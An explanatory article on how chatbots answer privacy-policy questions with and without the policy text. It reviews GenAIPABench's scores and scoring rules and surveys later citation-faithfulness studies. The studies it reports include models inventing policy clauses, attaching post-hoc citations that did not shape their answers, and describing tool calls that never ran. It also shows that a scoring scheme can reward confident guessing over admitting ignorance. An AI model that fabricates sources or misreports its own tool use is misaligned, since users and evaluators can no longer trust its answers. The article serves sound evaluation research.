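Hamid and colleagues asked three chatbots the same questions about the same privacy policies, sometimes giving them the policy text and sometimes only the company's name. Their benchmark, GenAIPABench, tests how well chatbots work as privacy assistants. According to their conference slides, they ran the experiments in July and August 2023 on ChatGPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI. ChatGPT-4 and Bing AI were differently tuned products built on the same model, GPT-4.

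Google and Microsoft have since replaced Bard and Bing AI with Gemini and Copilot, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. The comparison is still useful because later evaluations of how models answer privacy-policy questions have generally given them the policy.

### Questions, expert answers and grading

The researchers chose the policies of Uber, Spotify, Airbnb, Facebook and Twitter. They prepared 32 questions, four in each of eight categories: transparency, user control, limits on collecting and using data, security, privacy by design, communication with users, user education, and legal compliance.

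Three of the four questions in each category are general ones that the researchers distilled from FAQ pages, Reddit and Twitter. The fourth comes from an earlier study in which online workers wrote questions about apps' policies. The workers' questions tend to be simpler, like "How long is my data stored?", while a typical FAQ question is whether the company uses privacy-enhancing technologies such as differential privacy.

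Two experts wrote reference answers for different policies, then checked each other's answers against the original policies. Human graders compared the chatbots' answers with these and rated each one for relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness and reference (whether it cited the right part of the policy). The five ratings are combined into an overall score, reported on a scale from 10 to 100.

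Grading took five to ten minutes per answer. Asking all three chatbots every question once with the policy text and once without it produces 960 answers, which would take 80 to 160 hours to grade. That may help explain why such comparisons are rare.

The researchers shuffled the questions in each run and reset the conversation between conditions. Without the reset, a chatbot that had just received Uber's policy could have used it in the test without the policy. They repeated the runs but don't report how many times.

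### What the chatbots received

In the name-only condition, the researchers began by telling the chatbot that it would get questions about a named privacy policy, such as Uber's. In the supplied-text condition, they sent the policy in segments because they expected the chatbots to have length limits. A long policy may still have exceeded a 2023 chatbot's context window, in which case part of the text was no longer available when the researchers asked their questions.

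The experiment also had a summary condition with two versions. In one, the chatbot received the policy and summarised it. In the other, it received only the company's name and had to write a summary from that. In both versions, the researchers then reset the conversation, gave the chatbot its own summary and asked the questions.

In the version without the policy text, a chatbot could invent a clause in one conversation and receive it as source text in the next. For example, it might summarize Twang Strings' policy from the name alone and make up a seven-year retention period. In the next conversation, it could accurately repeat "seven years" from that summary. The answer would match the text in the context window but not the shop's real policy. The published results don't separate the two versions, so they can't show how often this happened.

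### Scores with and without the text

ChatGPT-4's median score for Uber's policy fell only slightly, from 96.5 to 91.1, when the researchers withheld the text. The table shows comparable results for the three chatbots where Hamid and colleagues report them.

| Chatbot | Text supplied | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | Uber: median 96.5; scores from 10 to 100 across the five policies | Uber: median 91.1; middle half of scores from 82 to 95.5; full range 10 to 100 |
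| Bard | Medians of 50.5 for Uber and 64 for Twitter | Twitter: at least a quarter of scores at 10; Uber: scores from 10 to 100 |
| Bing AI | Often 100 and rarely below 20 | Uber: at least a quarter of scores at 10 and at least a quarter at 82 or above |

The medians don't show how bad some answers were. Both with and without the policy text, some of ChatGPT-4's answers scored 10, which means they got the lowest rating on all five criteria.

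Bing AI's results for Uber are even more uneven. A quarter of its Uber scores are the lowest possible, yet Hamid and colleagues describe it as consistently proficient in the name-only condition, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

Chatbots sometimes seem to have done worse with a summary of the policy than with only the company's name. ChatGPT-4's median for Uber was 77.5 with a summary and 91.1 with the name alone. One plausible reason is that a summary leaves out details, and the chatbot then treats it as the whole policy. But Bing AI did better on Airbnb with summaries (a median of 97.75) than with the name alone (84.25).

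The scores are consistent with at least three explanations for ChatGPT-4's small loss on Uber. The model may have recalled the policy well, since Uber is famous. It may have guessed well from what policies usually contain. Or the supplied text may have helped less than it should have, for instance because the policy was long and given in pieces.

All three chatbots also did worse when the questions were reworded, Bing AI especially, even though they had the policies. Bing AI's median on reworded user questions about Uber's policy was only 68.5. The researchers prepared three rewordings of each question, most of them with the paraphrasing tool QuillBot. For example, "Does Uber minimize data retention periods?" could become "Does Uber hold onto data for less time?", which is close to the original but odder. Hamid and colleagues report this test only for the supplied-text condition, so it is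 unclear whether a chatbot without the policy would be more sensitive to wording.

### The questions they got wrong

Accuracy varied much more between questions than the overall medians suggest. The next table shows the lowest average accuracy that Hamid and colleagues report for each chatbot, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Chatbot | Lowest with the text | Lowest with only the name |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | −0.4: how the company makes its data processors follow privacy rules | −0.7: how it anonymises or aggregates data |
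| Bard | −1: how it prevents unauthorised access; whether it carries out privacy impact assessments | −1: how it handles data breaches and tells users about them |
| Bing AI | −1: whether it restricts data processing to specific purposes or contexts | −1: the same question |

Bing AI averaged −1 on the question about restrictions on processing, with or without the policies, which means the graders marked its answers wrong for all five companies. Three of the policies (Airbnb's, Spotify's and Uber's) don't contain the answer, so for those companies the chatbot should have said so.

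The question about privacy impact assessments, which are reviews of the risks a project poses to people's privacy, produced the oddest result. Bard got it wrong for all five companies even though it was given their policies, while Bing AI got a perfect 1 without them.

ChatGPT-4 averaged −0.7 on the question that asks for an anonymisation method. Four wrong answers and one partly correct one would produce that average. Anonymisation methods, like retention periods and the names of recipients, are hard to guess from other companies' policies. Without the text, ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate on user questions than on FAQ questions. Several user questions, such as whether the company shares data with third parties, have the same answer for most companies.

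Bard did well on some simple questions when it had the text, scoring 1 on how long the company stores data and on what data it collects. Without the text, its score on what data the company collects fell to 0.7. It scored −0.8 on whether a user can opt out of data collection and still use the app.

### Wrong references with the policy at hand

In GenAIPABench, the chatbots gave poor references even when the researchers had supplied the policy, so a wrong reference is not reliable evidence that a chatbot never had the document. Bard's reference scores were around −1 for most questions with the text and as low as −1 on several questions without it. ChatGPT-4's scores were negative on several questions with the text and fell to −0.6 on several FAQ questions without it.

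Bing AI's references got clearly worse without the policy text. Their scores were negative for most questions, whereas with the text they varied but were never deeply negative. A wrong reference from Bing AI was therefore some evidence that the policy was missing, while one from Bard was almost no evidence.

In their slides, Hamid and colleagues summarize the results for supplied policies as "Fails badly at referencing!" The chatbots often cited outdated training data even when they had the current policy, so a single answer can combine the two. For example, a chatbot might take a retention period from the policy the user pasted and a section number from an older version it learned in training. A user who couldn't find the clause in that section might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had invented the period.

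A correct reference is not proof of the opposite either. On one question, ChatGPT-4 got a perfect reference score in the name-only condition.

### Questions the policies don't answer

More than a third of the test questions had no explicit answer in the company's policy. For these, the correct response was that the policy doesn't contain enough information, and citing any section counted as a wrong reference. The number of these questions varied by company.

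| Policy | Estimated reading time | Questions without a stated answer, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 20 minutes | 15 |
| Twitter | 21 minutes | 14 |
| Airbnb | 27 minutes | 13 |
| Spotify | 32 minutes | 8 |
| Uber | 37 minutes | 8 |

On average, the chatbots scored highest on the policies of Facebook and Airbnb and lowest on those of Uber and Spotify. Hamid and colleagues think length was the decisive factor, because Facebook's policy is the shortest and Uber's is the longest. But shorter policies also leave more questions unanswered, and in this sample that pattern holds almost perfectly. Five policies are too few to tell whether the chatbots struggled with long texts or did well at recognising when a policy didn't answer a question.

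When the researchers compared questions instead of policies, chatbots generally scored higher on those the policies answered. The clearest exception was "Has there ever been a security breach?", which none of the five policies answers. It averaged 8.4 out of 10 across chatbots, policies and rewordings, among the five highest-scoring questions. The question about restrictions on processing had the lowest average, 4.23.

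Hamid and colleagues suggest that generative AI's tendency to make things up might explain the exceptions. This seems unlikely for the breach question, since inventing a breach, or an assurance that there had been none, should have lowered the score. A simpler explanation is that companies rarely list past breaches in their privacy policies, so a chatbot can infer that the policy doesn't mention any.

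The answer "The policy doesn't mention any past breaches" is probably true for Twang Strings and nearly every other company. In the name-only condition, a chatbot could therefore get full marks for accuracy by giving this answer without any knowledge of the policy.

The question "How does the policy address potential conflicts of interest in data usage or sharing?" is harder in this respect because it implies that the policy addresses such conflicts, and three of the five policies don't. It averaged 5.2, the second-lowest score. The wording may have led the chatbots to invent a clause, but the score may also be low because the topic is more abstract than breaches.

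### Better results on two laws

The researchers also asked six questions about each of two privacy laws, the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The questions covered who must comply, how to comply, fines, encryption, the definitions of personal and sensitive information, and people's rights.

ChatGPT-4 got top marks on every criterion, including reference, and consistently cited the relevant articles of the laws. It could therefore cite a legal text correctly, at least one widely quoted online by article number, so its weak references to company policies were not due to a general inability to cite.

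Bing AI's answers were also accurate and complete, but it lost points for citing online articles about the laws instead of the laws themselves. Bard left out some details in three of the six answers and got −1 for reference on every question about both laws. Its answers about the GDPR were much better than its citations would suggest.

Besides the wider online coverage of laws, easier questions may have contributed to these better results, since none of them was about content missing from the text.

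### Limits of the experiment

Hamid and colleagues scored the answers but did not record how the chatbots arrived at them. They note that without the text, a chatbot had to rely on its training or, if it could search, find the policy online. Bing AI could search the web, so some of its answers may have come from the real policy even when it was given only a name. The researchers used ChatGPT-4 through OpenAI's API, where it presumably could not search, so its answers were more likely remembered from training or made up. Its score of 91.1 doesn't show the proportion of each.

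All five companies are famous, so the name-only scores are a poor guide to small companies such as Twang Strings.

The published results also don't show how often a chatbot replied that it did not have the policy. A low score in the name-only condition could come from a confidently invented answer or from a refusal that the graders marked down, and the difference would matter to a user.

Some of the medians are based on only eight user questions per policy, so one or two unusual answers can move them noticeably. Hamid and colleagues report no statistical tests of the difference between conditions. They also don't say whether the graders knew which answers came from chatbots that had the policy. Knowing this could have influenced close decisions between "correct" and "partly correct".

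Some of the printed figures are unusable. One of Bard's ranges ends below where it starts, and one of its minimum scores is a jumble of digits and commas. Hamid and colleagues also take Bing AI's name-only median of 84.25 for Airbnb to mean that over half of its answers got the maximum score, but the median would then be 100. Large differences, such as Bard's consistently poor references, are probably reliable, though gaps of a few points between two medians are much less so.

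### What later evaluations tested

Later evaluations have tested newer models on privacy policies, but those described here do not report a name-only condition. The most direct update on the models is *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), in which Aryal, Saha and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of ten policies from popular Android apps, including TikTok, Instagram and WhatsApp. They compared the models with six older programs on tasks such as finding contradictions and checking compliance with privacy laws.

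The models matched or beat the older programs on most tasks. One of those programs, PolicyLint, reported five contradictions in the ten policies. All five were in the fashion retailer Shein's policy, and the researchers judged them all to be false alarms. The models found substantially more contradictions.

The models still missed information when they had the text. Aryal and colleagues also had them label the third parties that receive data in a set of policies that experts had already labelled. On average, 91.4% of the models' labels agreed with the experts', but the models found only 70.8% of what the experts had marked. The researchers consider this comparable to the agreement between human annotators, so some of the gap may reflect disagreement about what should be labelled.

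*Harnessing Generative AI for Enhancing User Privacy Awareness* (Mukherjee and Gutierrez, 2025) compared the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with human readers in judging how well websites' privacy statements meet New Zealand's Privacy Act. The study covered 15 popular websites, and the chatbots agreed with the human readings about 75% of the time on average, according to *Can gen AI be a privacy expert?* (2026), an account by the researchers' university, AUT. Claude agreed more than 85% of the time, which would put the other two at around 70%.

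AUT describes the chatbots as reading the statements but doesn't explain whether the researchers pasted in the text, gave a link or only named the website. That detail matters more than the percentages for understanding what chatbots do without a policy. If the chatbots had only a link, for example, some of the disagreements could have come from failed downloads.

Other evaluations test more directly how models handle questions that a policy doesn't answer. *GIER* (2025), which tests a way for models to revise their own answers, uses 100 questions from PrivacyQA, the same collection that supplied GenAIPABench's user questions. The model has to decide whether the policy answers the question and, if so, pick out the sentences that do. This tests whether a model can recognise that a policy doesn't answer a question, but only when the model has the policy text. The expert answers also leave out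 relevant sentences in a few cases.

Evaluations of privacy assistants sometimes use incomplete policy texts by accident. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), about an early version of the assistant by Freiberger and colleagues, lists 13 chat answers that were wrong because the software had captured only parts of four policies. One of these answers was that there were "no clear details about the security measures".

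*Privy* (2026) presents a browser assistant that helps people exercise their privacy rights, for instance by requesting deletion of their data. This assistant also works from the policies, and it can show users word-for-word excerpts with links to the source so they can check the text themselves. The researchers tested how well it extracts rights and the ways to exercise them from the policies of 14 websites, and ran a separate study with 15 users.

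The wider field has the same focus. *SoK* (Pan, LaChance and colleagues, 2026) reviews 290 papers from 2010 to 2025 on privacy policies and similar documents, 205 of which deal with analysing them. It names hallucination as a problem for methods based on language models, but none of the 21 research opportunities it lists concerns models that answer without the document.

This gap also makes the supplied-text results harder to interpret. If GPT-5.2 answers a question about Instagram's policy correctly when given the text, the answer may have come from that text, from its training data or from a guess based on other policies. A name-only test would show how many of the same questions it answers correctly without the text. In 2023, ChatGPT-4's median score for Uber's policy was only about five points lower without the text.

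## What accuracy and reference scores show and hide

That median combines marks on five metrics, only one of which is accuracy. In GenAIPABench, graders give every answer one of three possible marks on each metric.

| Metric | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevant to the question | Partly relevant | Not relevant |
| Accuracy | Entirely correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
| Clarity | Easy to understand | Somewhat clear | Confusing |
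| Completeness | Comprehensive | Lacks minor information | Lacks important details |
| Reference | Correctly cites the relevant section | Mentions the section without an explicit citation | Gives a wrong reference |

Hamid and colleagues add up the five marks and rescale the sum:

overall score = (sum + 5) / 10 × 9 + 1

The resulting score runs from 1 to 10 and is multiplied by ten in most of the results. On the larger scale, an answer loses 4.5 points when one of its marks drops from +1 to +0.5, and another 13.5 when that mark drops to −1. Graders can't give a mark of zero, so they have no neutral option when a metric doesn't fit a reply.

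### What the numbers can mean

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long Twang Strings keeps order records. The right answer, 24 months, is in section 4 of the shop's policy.

| Answer | Relevance | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Reference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24 months (section 4)" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 100 |
| "24 months (section 7)" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 82 |
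| "Seven years (section 7)", if graders find it complete | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 64 |
| "Seven years (section 7)", if they don't | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 46 |

The last two rows show the same false answer. One grader might call it complete because it gives a period, which is all the user asked for, while another might call it incomplete because it omits the important detail, the real period. Hamid and colleagues don't say which grader is right, and the choice changes the score by 18 points.

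A false answer scores at least 46 if graders find it fully relevant and clear, and language models usually write relevant, clear answers. Hamid and colleagues call the chatbots' answers clear and relevant in their slides but describe accuracy as "a hit and miss". They also warn that fluent wrong answers could mislead users.

Many of Bard's and Bing AI's name-only answers scored 10, which requires an answer to be irrelevant and confusing as well as wrong. If the graders applied the metrics as written, those answers were probably not fluent inventions like "seven years". They may have been error messages, or refusals that the graders marked down on every metric.

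At the other end of the scale, an answer with even one −1 can't score more than 82. That score recurs in the name-only results, as ChatGPT-4's lower quartile for Uber, its median on user questions about Twitter and Bing AI's upper quartile for Uber. This would fit many answers being perfect except for a wrong reference, and the chatbots' references were poor. But one full mark and four half marks also add up to 82, so a vague answer with a vague reference could get the same score. Some of the published figures may also be averages over repeated runs, since no single answer can score 91.1, for example.

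ChatGPT-4's median of 91.1 for Uber is harder to explain. Half of its scores must have been above 82, which is impossible for an answer with a wrong reference, and Uber's policy answers 24 of the 32 questions. Either ChatGPT-4 had memorized much of the layout of Uber's policy, or the graders didn't deduct points when it cited nothing. Both are possible because Hamid and colleagues don't define a mark for an answer without a citation.

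### No mark for "I don't have this policy"

They don't define a mark for abstention either. Suppose graders find the reply "I don't have this policy" relevant and clear but incomplete, and give it −1 for the missing reference. The reply then scores 46 if they mark it incorrect for accuracy because it doesn't match the experts' answer, or 64 if they mark it correct because it is true.

The false answer "seven years" also scores 46 or 64. The honest reply can therefore score 18 points more than the invented one, the same, or 18 points less, depending on how graders handle accuracy for one reply and completeness for the other. A lucky guess that cites the wrong section scores 82, which is always higher than the honest reply's score.

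Even with the scores most favourable to honesty, 64 against 46, a chatbot would score higher on average by guessing whenever its guess is more likely right than wrong. For the 34 common clauses that Xie and colleagues studied, always choosing the likelier answer would be right about 79% of the time. If the chatbot's references were always wrong, this strategy would average about 74 on this scale, ten points more than always admitting that it had no policy. GenAIPABench's questions are more varied, so the exact figure wouldn't apply to them.

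### Questions the policy leaves open

When a question asks about something the policy doesn't state, an answer that cites any section scores −1 for reference. Hamid and colleagues don't specify the score for an answer that correctly cites nothing.

The question about past security breaches, which none of the five policies answers, averaged 84 on the larger scale. An answer that cited a section couldn't score above 82, so at least some answers must have cited nothing without getting −1 for it. Those answers probably got a full mark instead.

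Under that reading, a program could score well without reading either policy. If it answered every question with "The policy doesn't contain enough information to answer," it would score 100 on every unstated-content question and 46 on the others. Its average would be 71 for Facebook, where 15 of the 32 questions have no stated answer, and about 60 for Uber, where only eight have none. The program would therefore reproduce the finding that Facebook's policy was easier than Uber's.

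Across all five policies it would average about 66. Bard averaged 62.2 on FAQ questions and 73.3 on user questions, or about 65 overall. Hamid and colleagues don't specify which conditions those averages cover, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a score in the mid-60s is no evidence that a chatbot has any information about a company.

In the name-only condition, a chatbot might reply, "I don't have enough information to answer that," and mean that it hasn't seen the policy. This is nearly the same as the experts' answer to an unstated-content question, so a grader could easily give it full marks. The same reply would score 46 or 64 on a question that the policy does answer.

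### What a reference adds

A chatbot gets the same accuracy mark whether it read "24 months" in Twang Strings' policy or guessed it, but its reference can help distinguish the two. If it cites section 12 when the policy has only nine sections, it may well have guessed the period, or remembered it but not where it appeared. A correct citation of section 4 makes a guess less likely, because companies number their sections differently.

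Headings are much weaker evidence than numbers. A model that has seen thousands of policies can guess that the answer is under a heading like "Data retention". GenAIPABench gives +0.5 for mentioning the right section without an explicit citation, so a guessed heading could earn that score, or +1 from a generous grader.

The chatbots in GenAIPABench often gave poor references even when they had the policy, so a wrong section number doesn't prove that the model guessed.

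### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Newer models make the same mistake even when they are given the documents. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models PDFs averaging about 41 pages and asked 1,897 questions. Each model had to answer and draw a box around every paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer.

To find out which evidence was essential, the researchers hid one element at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer. Their main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy, counts a response only if an AI judge gives the answer at least 4 out of 5 and the evidence is also good enough. The evidence needs either 4 out of 5 for relevance from the judge or boxes that match at least 60% of the essential elements.

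| Model | Answer score | Strict Attributed Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The top three models are practically tied on answers alone, but with evidence included, Gemini's score is more than four times Qwen3.6-Plus's. The answer score averages graded marks, while Strict Attributed Accuracy is the percentage of responses that pass, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of correct answers with bad evidence.

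Despite these wrong citations, most of the correct answers presumably came from the document rather than from guessing, because Ma and colleagues removed any question that one of the models, Qwen3-VL-235B, could answer without it. Other models may have known some of the remaining answers. GenAIPABench does not filter out questions that a model can answer without the document.

Imprecise boxes around the right element explain little of the gap. They caused only 1% to 5% of the failures that the researchers broke down, while 35% to 52% involved the wrong page or the wrong element.

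But having to give coordinates seems to be a large part of the problem. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 719 of the CiteVQA questions. When the models had to give coordinates, between 82% and 97% of their correct answers lacked adequate evidence. When they could quote the evidence and leave separate software to find it on the page, the share fell to between 39% and 65%. The answers were about as good either way.

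A chatbot usually cites a policy by quoting it or naming a section, so the figures for quotations, which are still high, are more relevant here. Some of the remaining errors could come from the software that located the quotations. The test also didn't include the strongest commercial models.

### Citations attached afterwards

A correct citation can also accompany an answer that didn't come from the cited source. Some systems are designed to draft the answer first and add or check citations later. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared these systems with ones that write the answer and its citations together. They found a consistent trade-off between coverage and the correctness of citations.

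Suppose a model writes from memory that Spotify deletes search queries after 90 days. The software then finds section 6 of Spotify's policy and adds a link to it. Both the answer and the link are right, and GenAIPABench would give full marks, although the model was never shown the policy. If Spotify changed the period to 60 days, the software might attach the same link to the old number.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, but faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. The paper calls it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a source that seems to fit.

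To test for this behaviour, the researchers had Command R+, a model Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents, answer questions using Wikipedia passages. They copied a short phrase from each answer into a passage that didn't otherwise support it, then asked again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but hadn't been cited before.

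In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

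The researchers also checked how often the model would have cited each altered passage without the added words. They had selected some of the passages because the model had already cited them for another sentence, so the rate for those was 100%. With the added words, the model cited 79% to 90% of them by a loose count, which doesn't by itself show that post-rationalization was common.

The main version of the test used passages the model hadn't cited. The added words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three question sets based on Wikipedia, but only 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. We can't tell from these results what the rate would be for privacy policies.

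Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation, that the model may have cited the altered passage in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. That the citation moved so easily shows that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. A citation is therefore unreliable evidence of where an answer came from.

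Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than that model, though the study could have missed improvements of a few percentage points. One agent did slightly worse on one set of questions.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that checking a citation against its source can't detect post-rationalization, because the source does support the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that the answer's wording can't establish whether it occurred either.

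The same caution applies when researchers supply the policy. Aryal and colleagues gave their models ten app policies and could trace the overwhelming majority of the models' findings to those texts. This makes invented clauses an unlikely explanation for the results, but it doesn't rule out that the models relied partly on memory.

### Reporting the results separately

Researchers could avoid much of this ambiguity by publishing the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each condition, instead of one combined score. "I don't have the policy" would count as an abstention. "The policy doesn't say" would count as an answer, and it would be correct only for unstated-content questions.

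A full set of citation scores would show how many answers cited nothing, how many of the cited sections exist, and how many of those support the claim. A program can check whether a policy has a section 12, but someone has to read the section to judge whether it supports the claim, preferably in the version in force on the day of the test.

Researchers in other fields already separate some of these outcomes. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between inventing a reference, declining to give one and naming a real paper with wrong details. The study was prompted by an earlier audit, which found that 18 of the 30 references in a published surgery paper were fabricated. Some invented references in that audit had real identifiers that led to unrelated papers, so checking only that the identifier worked would not have caught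 them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise separates measuring whether sources support a text from measuring whether its citations are correct and complete.

Khan and Bhuyan list "I don't know" replies in a separate table. The rate ranged from 15% to 52%, depending on the model and question set, even though all four models had the same origin. A reader of the citation results alone would not know that one model declined about half the questions in one set.

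The next table shows how much a combined score can hide. It compares two imaginary chatbots that are asked 100 questions and given only the company names. The policies answer all 100 questions. Chatbot A always guesses and is right half the time, but its references are always wrong. Chatbot B answers only the 25 questions for which it remembers both the clause and the section.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
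|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 75 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0 | 25 |
| Average score if an abstention earns 46 | 64 | 59.5 |
| Average score if an abstention earns 64 | 64 | 73 |

Here a false answer scores 46. Chatbot A scores higher if graders treat an abstention as incorrect, and chatbot B scores higher if they treat it as a true statement. GenAIPABench's published rules allow either treatment. From the counts, a user planning to send a deletion request could see that half of chatbot A's answers were false and none of chatbot B's were.

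## Telling memory, retrieval and invention apart

Counting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately still doesn't show how a chatbot arrived at the correct ones. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the wording of the answers doesn't show this either. Researchers therefore have to change what is available to the model and see whether its answers change.

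### Six controls

Turning off web search in a new conversation with no attached files rules out retrieval. With search on, researchers need a log of every query and page and the text the model received, since a page can load without its main content. If a clause in the answer appears nowhere in the log, the model didn't get it from the web, but it may have answered from memory even when the clause is there.

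The log has to come from the software, because models sometimes describe searches that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines runs by 13 models that ended in a wrong result. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of these runs included fabricated tool use. In 469 of the wrong runs by commercial models, no tool ran. In 462 of those, the model wrote a tool request and its final answer together, so the software ended the run before the tool could start. Other software might give quite different rates.

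Asking a model about a fictional company's privacy policy shows what it produces from the question and its general knowledge. The company's name can affect the result, since a model might refuse to answer about "Zyxqor Data Systems" but describe the policy of an invented shop with an ordinary name. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates names that sound invented, such as the country "Karvistan", from plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The invented company should be in the same trade and country as the real company it is compared with.

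The wording of a question may affect how often the model borrows another company's clause. In *Writability and the Pathway* (2026), researchers added facts to a model and then asked about things they had not added. On average, 68% to 81% of the answers to questions in the standard wording matched a fact the researchers had added about something else, compared with 4% to 31% for natural questions.

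If search stays on, the model also has to conclude that the policy doesn't exist. *MuninAI* (2026) tests this with 100 nonexistent papers. Two models declined 98% and 100% of the time. A third made about ten tool calls per paper and then often stopped without replying, which could be miscounted as abstention.

Researchers can also supply a real policy with one clause altered, for example by changing Twang Strings' retention period from 24 months to 27. A model that answers "27 months" almost certainly used the altered copy, because no genuine version contains that period and it is an unlikely guess. "24 months" suggests memory, or a guess by a model that did not use the text. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) uses a similar control for AI agents in simulated laboratories. It changes the hidden truth but keeps the task description word for word, so an agent that remembered the published case would give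 the old conclusion. The results suggested that agents needed evidence from their own experiments.

*LastingBench* (2025) instead changed the questions to contradict the originals and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, still gave the original answer to 40% of the changed questions in one set. Careless reading could explain some of these cases, since the supplied text still contained the original answer.

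A clause revised after the training data ended is especially useful because memory, retrieval and invention tend to produce different answers. For the video service in the earlier example, "12 months" suggests memory, "24 months" suggests retrieval, and any other period suggests invention. Both periods are easy to guess, so a clause with unusual values would make a better test.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested language models on 115 questions about changes to German law after November 2024. In one condition, the models had no legal texts or web access, but the prompt still told them to use only the texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined. It reached the right conclusion 40% of the time but never got full marks for its reasoning. Many questions had two possible answers, so guessing could produce a similar score.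 A model that applied the old law correctly would have got nearly all the questions wrong.

Web search raised ChatGPT-5.1's share of right conclusions to only 47%, and the model got full marks for applying the right version of the law in 17% of cases. When the researchers' software supplied only provisions in force on the relevant date, the share of right conclusions was 83%. A search log should therefore record which version of a policy the software fetched.

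An outdated answer is wrong, but it can be evidence of memory, so researchers should count it separately. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) does this for 503 figures in Norwegian law. Google's Gemma 4 gave the correct figure 23 times, an earlier figure 26 times, some other wrong figure 419 times and no usable answer 35 times. Most of the errors were therefore not memories of an old rule, though some could have been figures from a different rule.

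A model's training cutoff can be uncertain. *Priced Guidance* (2026) checked it by giving models only the titles of research papers and scoring what they recalled. Recall was high for papers up to November 2025 and fell sharply for later papers.

Comparing a famous company with an obscure one tests whether exposure in training matters. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models received the first 40% of various riddles. All nine completed one that is widespread online, while no model could complete some of the others. For privacy policies, the two companies should be in the same business, and their policies should give the same answers to the test questions. Otherwise a model might score higher on the famous company only because that company's policy is more typical.

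### Checking quotations against old copies

If search is off, a long, accurate quotation is better evidence of memory than a correct paraphrase. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives the usual minimum length for such a quotation as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and criticises a study that counted matches of only five words. In 24 of its 243 tests, that study reported that a model had memorised 20% to 51% of a book, although no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce.

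Even 37 matching words may be too few to show that a model memorised a particular company's privacy policy, because thousands of companies use the same policy generators. A model that reproduces a whole paragraph has probably memorised it, but perhaps from another company's website. Researchers should therefore search for the passage in other companies' policies too.

Telling these apart also requires dated copies of the policy, such as those in the Wayback Machine. If a model reproduces a distinctive passage that appears only in a 2023 version, that suggests it learned that version. If the passage first appeared after the training data ended, the model must have received it some other way. As Cooper warns, the question may contain the words, so matches with the prompt don't count.

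*From Small to Large* (2026) tested whether naming a source helps models recall its text. The researchers gave models the first half of each of 180 medical exam questions and asked for the rest, either naming the source or calling the text only a medical exam question. Naming the source didn't help, and they found no sign of word-for-word memory. Researchers could run the same test on a privacy policy by supplying half a clause with and without the company's name.

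In another common test, the model has to pick the original text from four versions. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna favoured the original for 47.2% of published texts, well above the 25% expected by chance. But it did exactly as well on the control texts, so the researchers attribute the result to clues in the wording rather than memory.

Access to documents also helps models quote accurately. *mimeo* (2026) used software to check quoted passages against stored sources. The software found 92% of the passages when the model used a tool built from those sources and 86% when it used a keyword search, but only 28% to 50% when the model had no documents.

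The table shows what each route should produce under the six controls. It omits abstention, which is visible in the reply.

| Control | Training memory | Retrieval | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search off, then on, with a log | Specific details with search off | Specific details only with search on, and the clause is in the log | Typical clauses with search off; with it on, the log lacks the clause |
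| Fictional company | Nothing specific, or another company's clause | No policy found, or the wrong company's | Typical clauses under the invented name |
| One clause altered in the supplied policy | The original clause | The altered clause, read from the supplied copy | A typical clause, whatever the copy contains |
| Clause revised after the training data ended | The old clause | The new clause, if the software fetches the current page | Usually neither |
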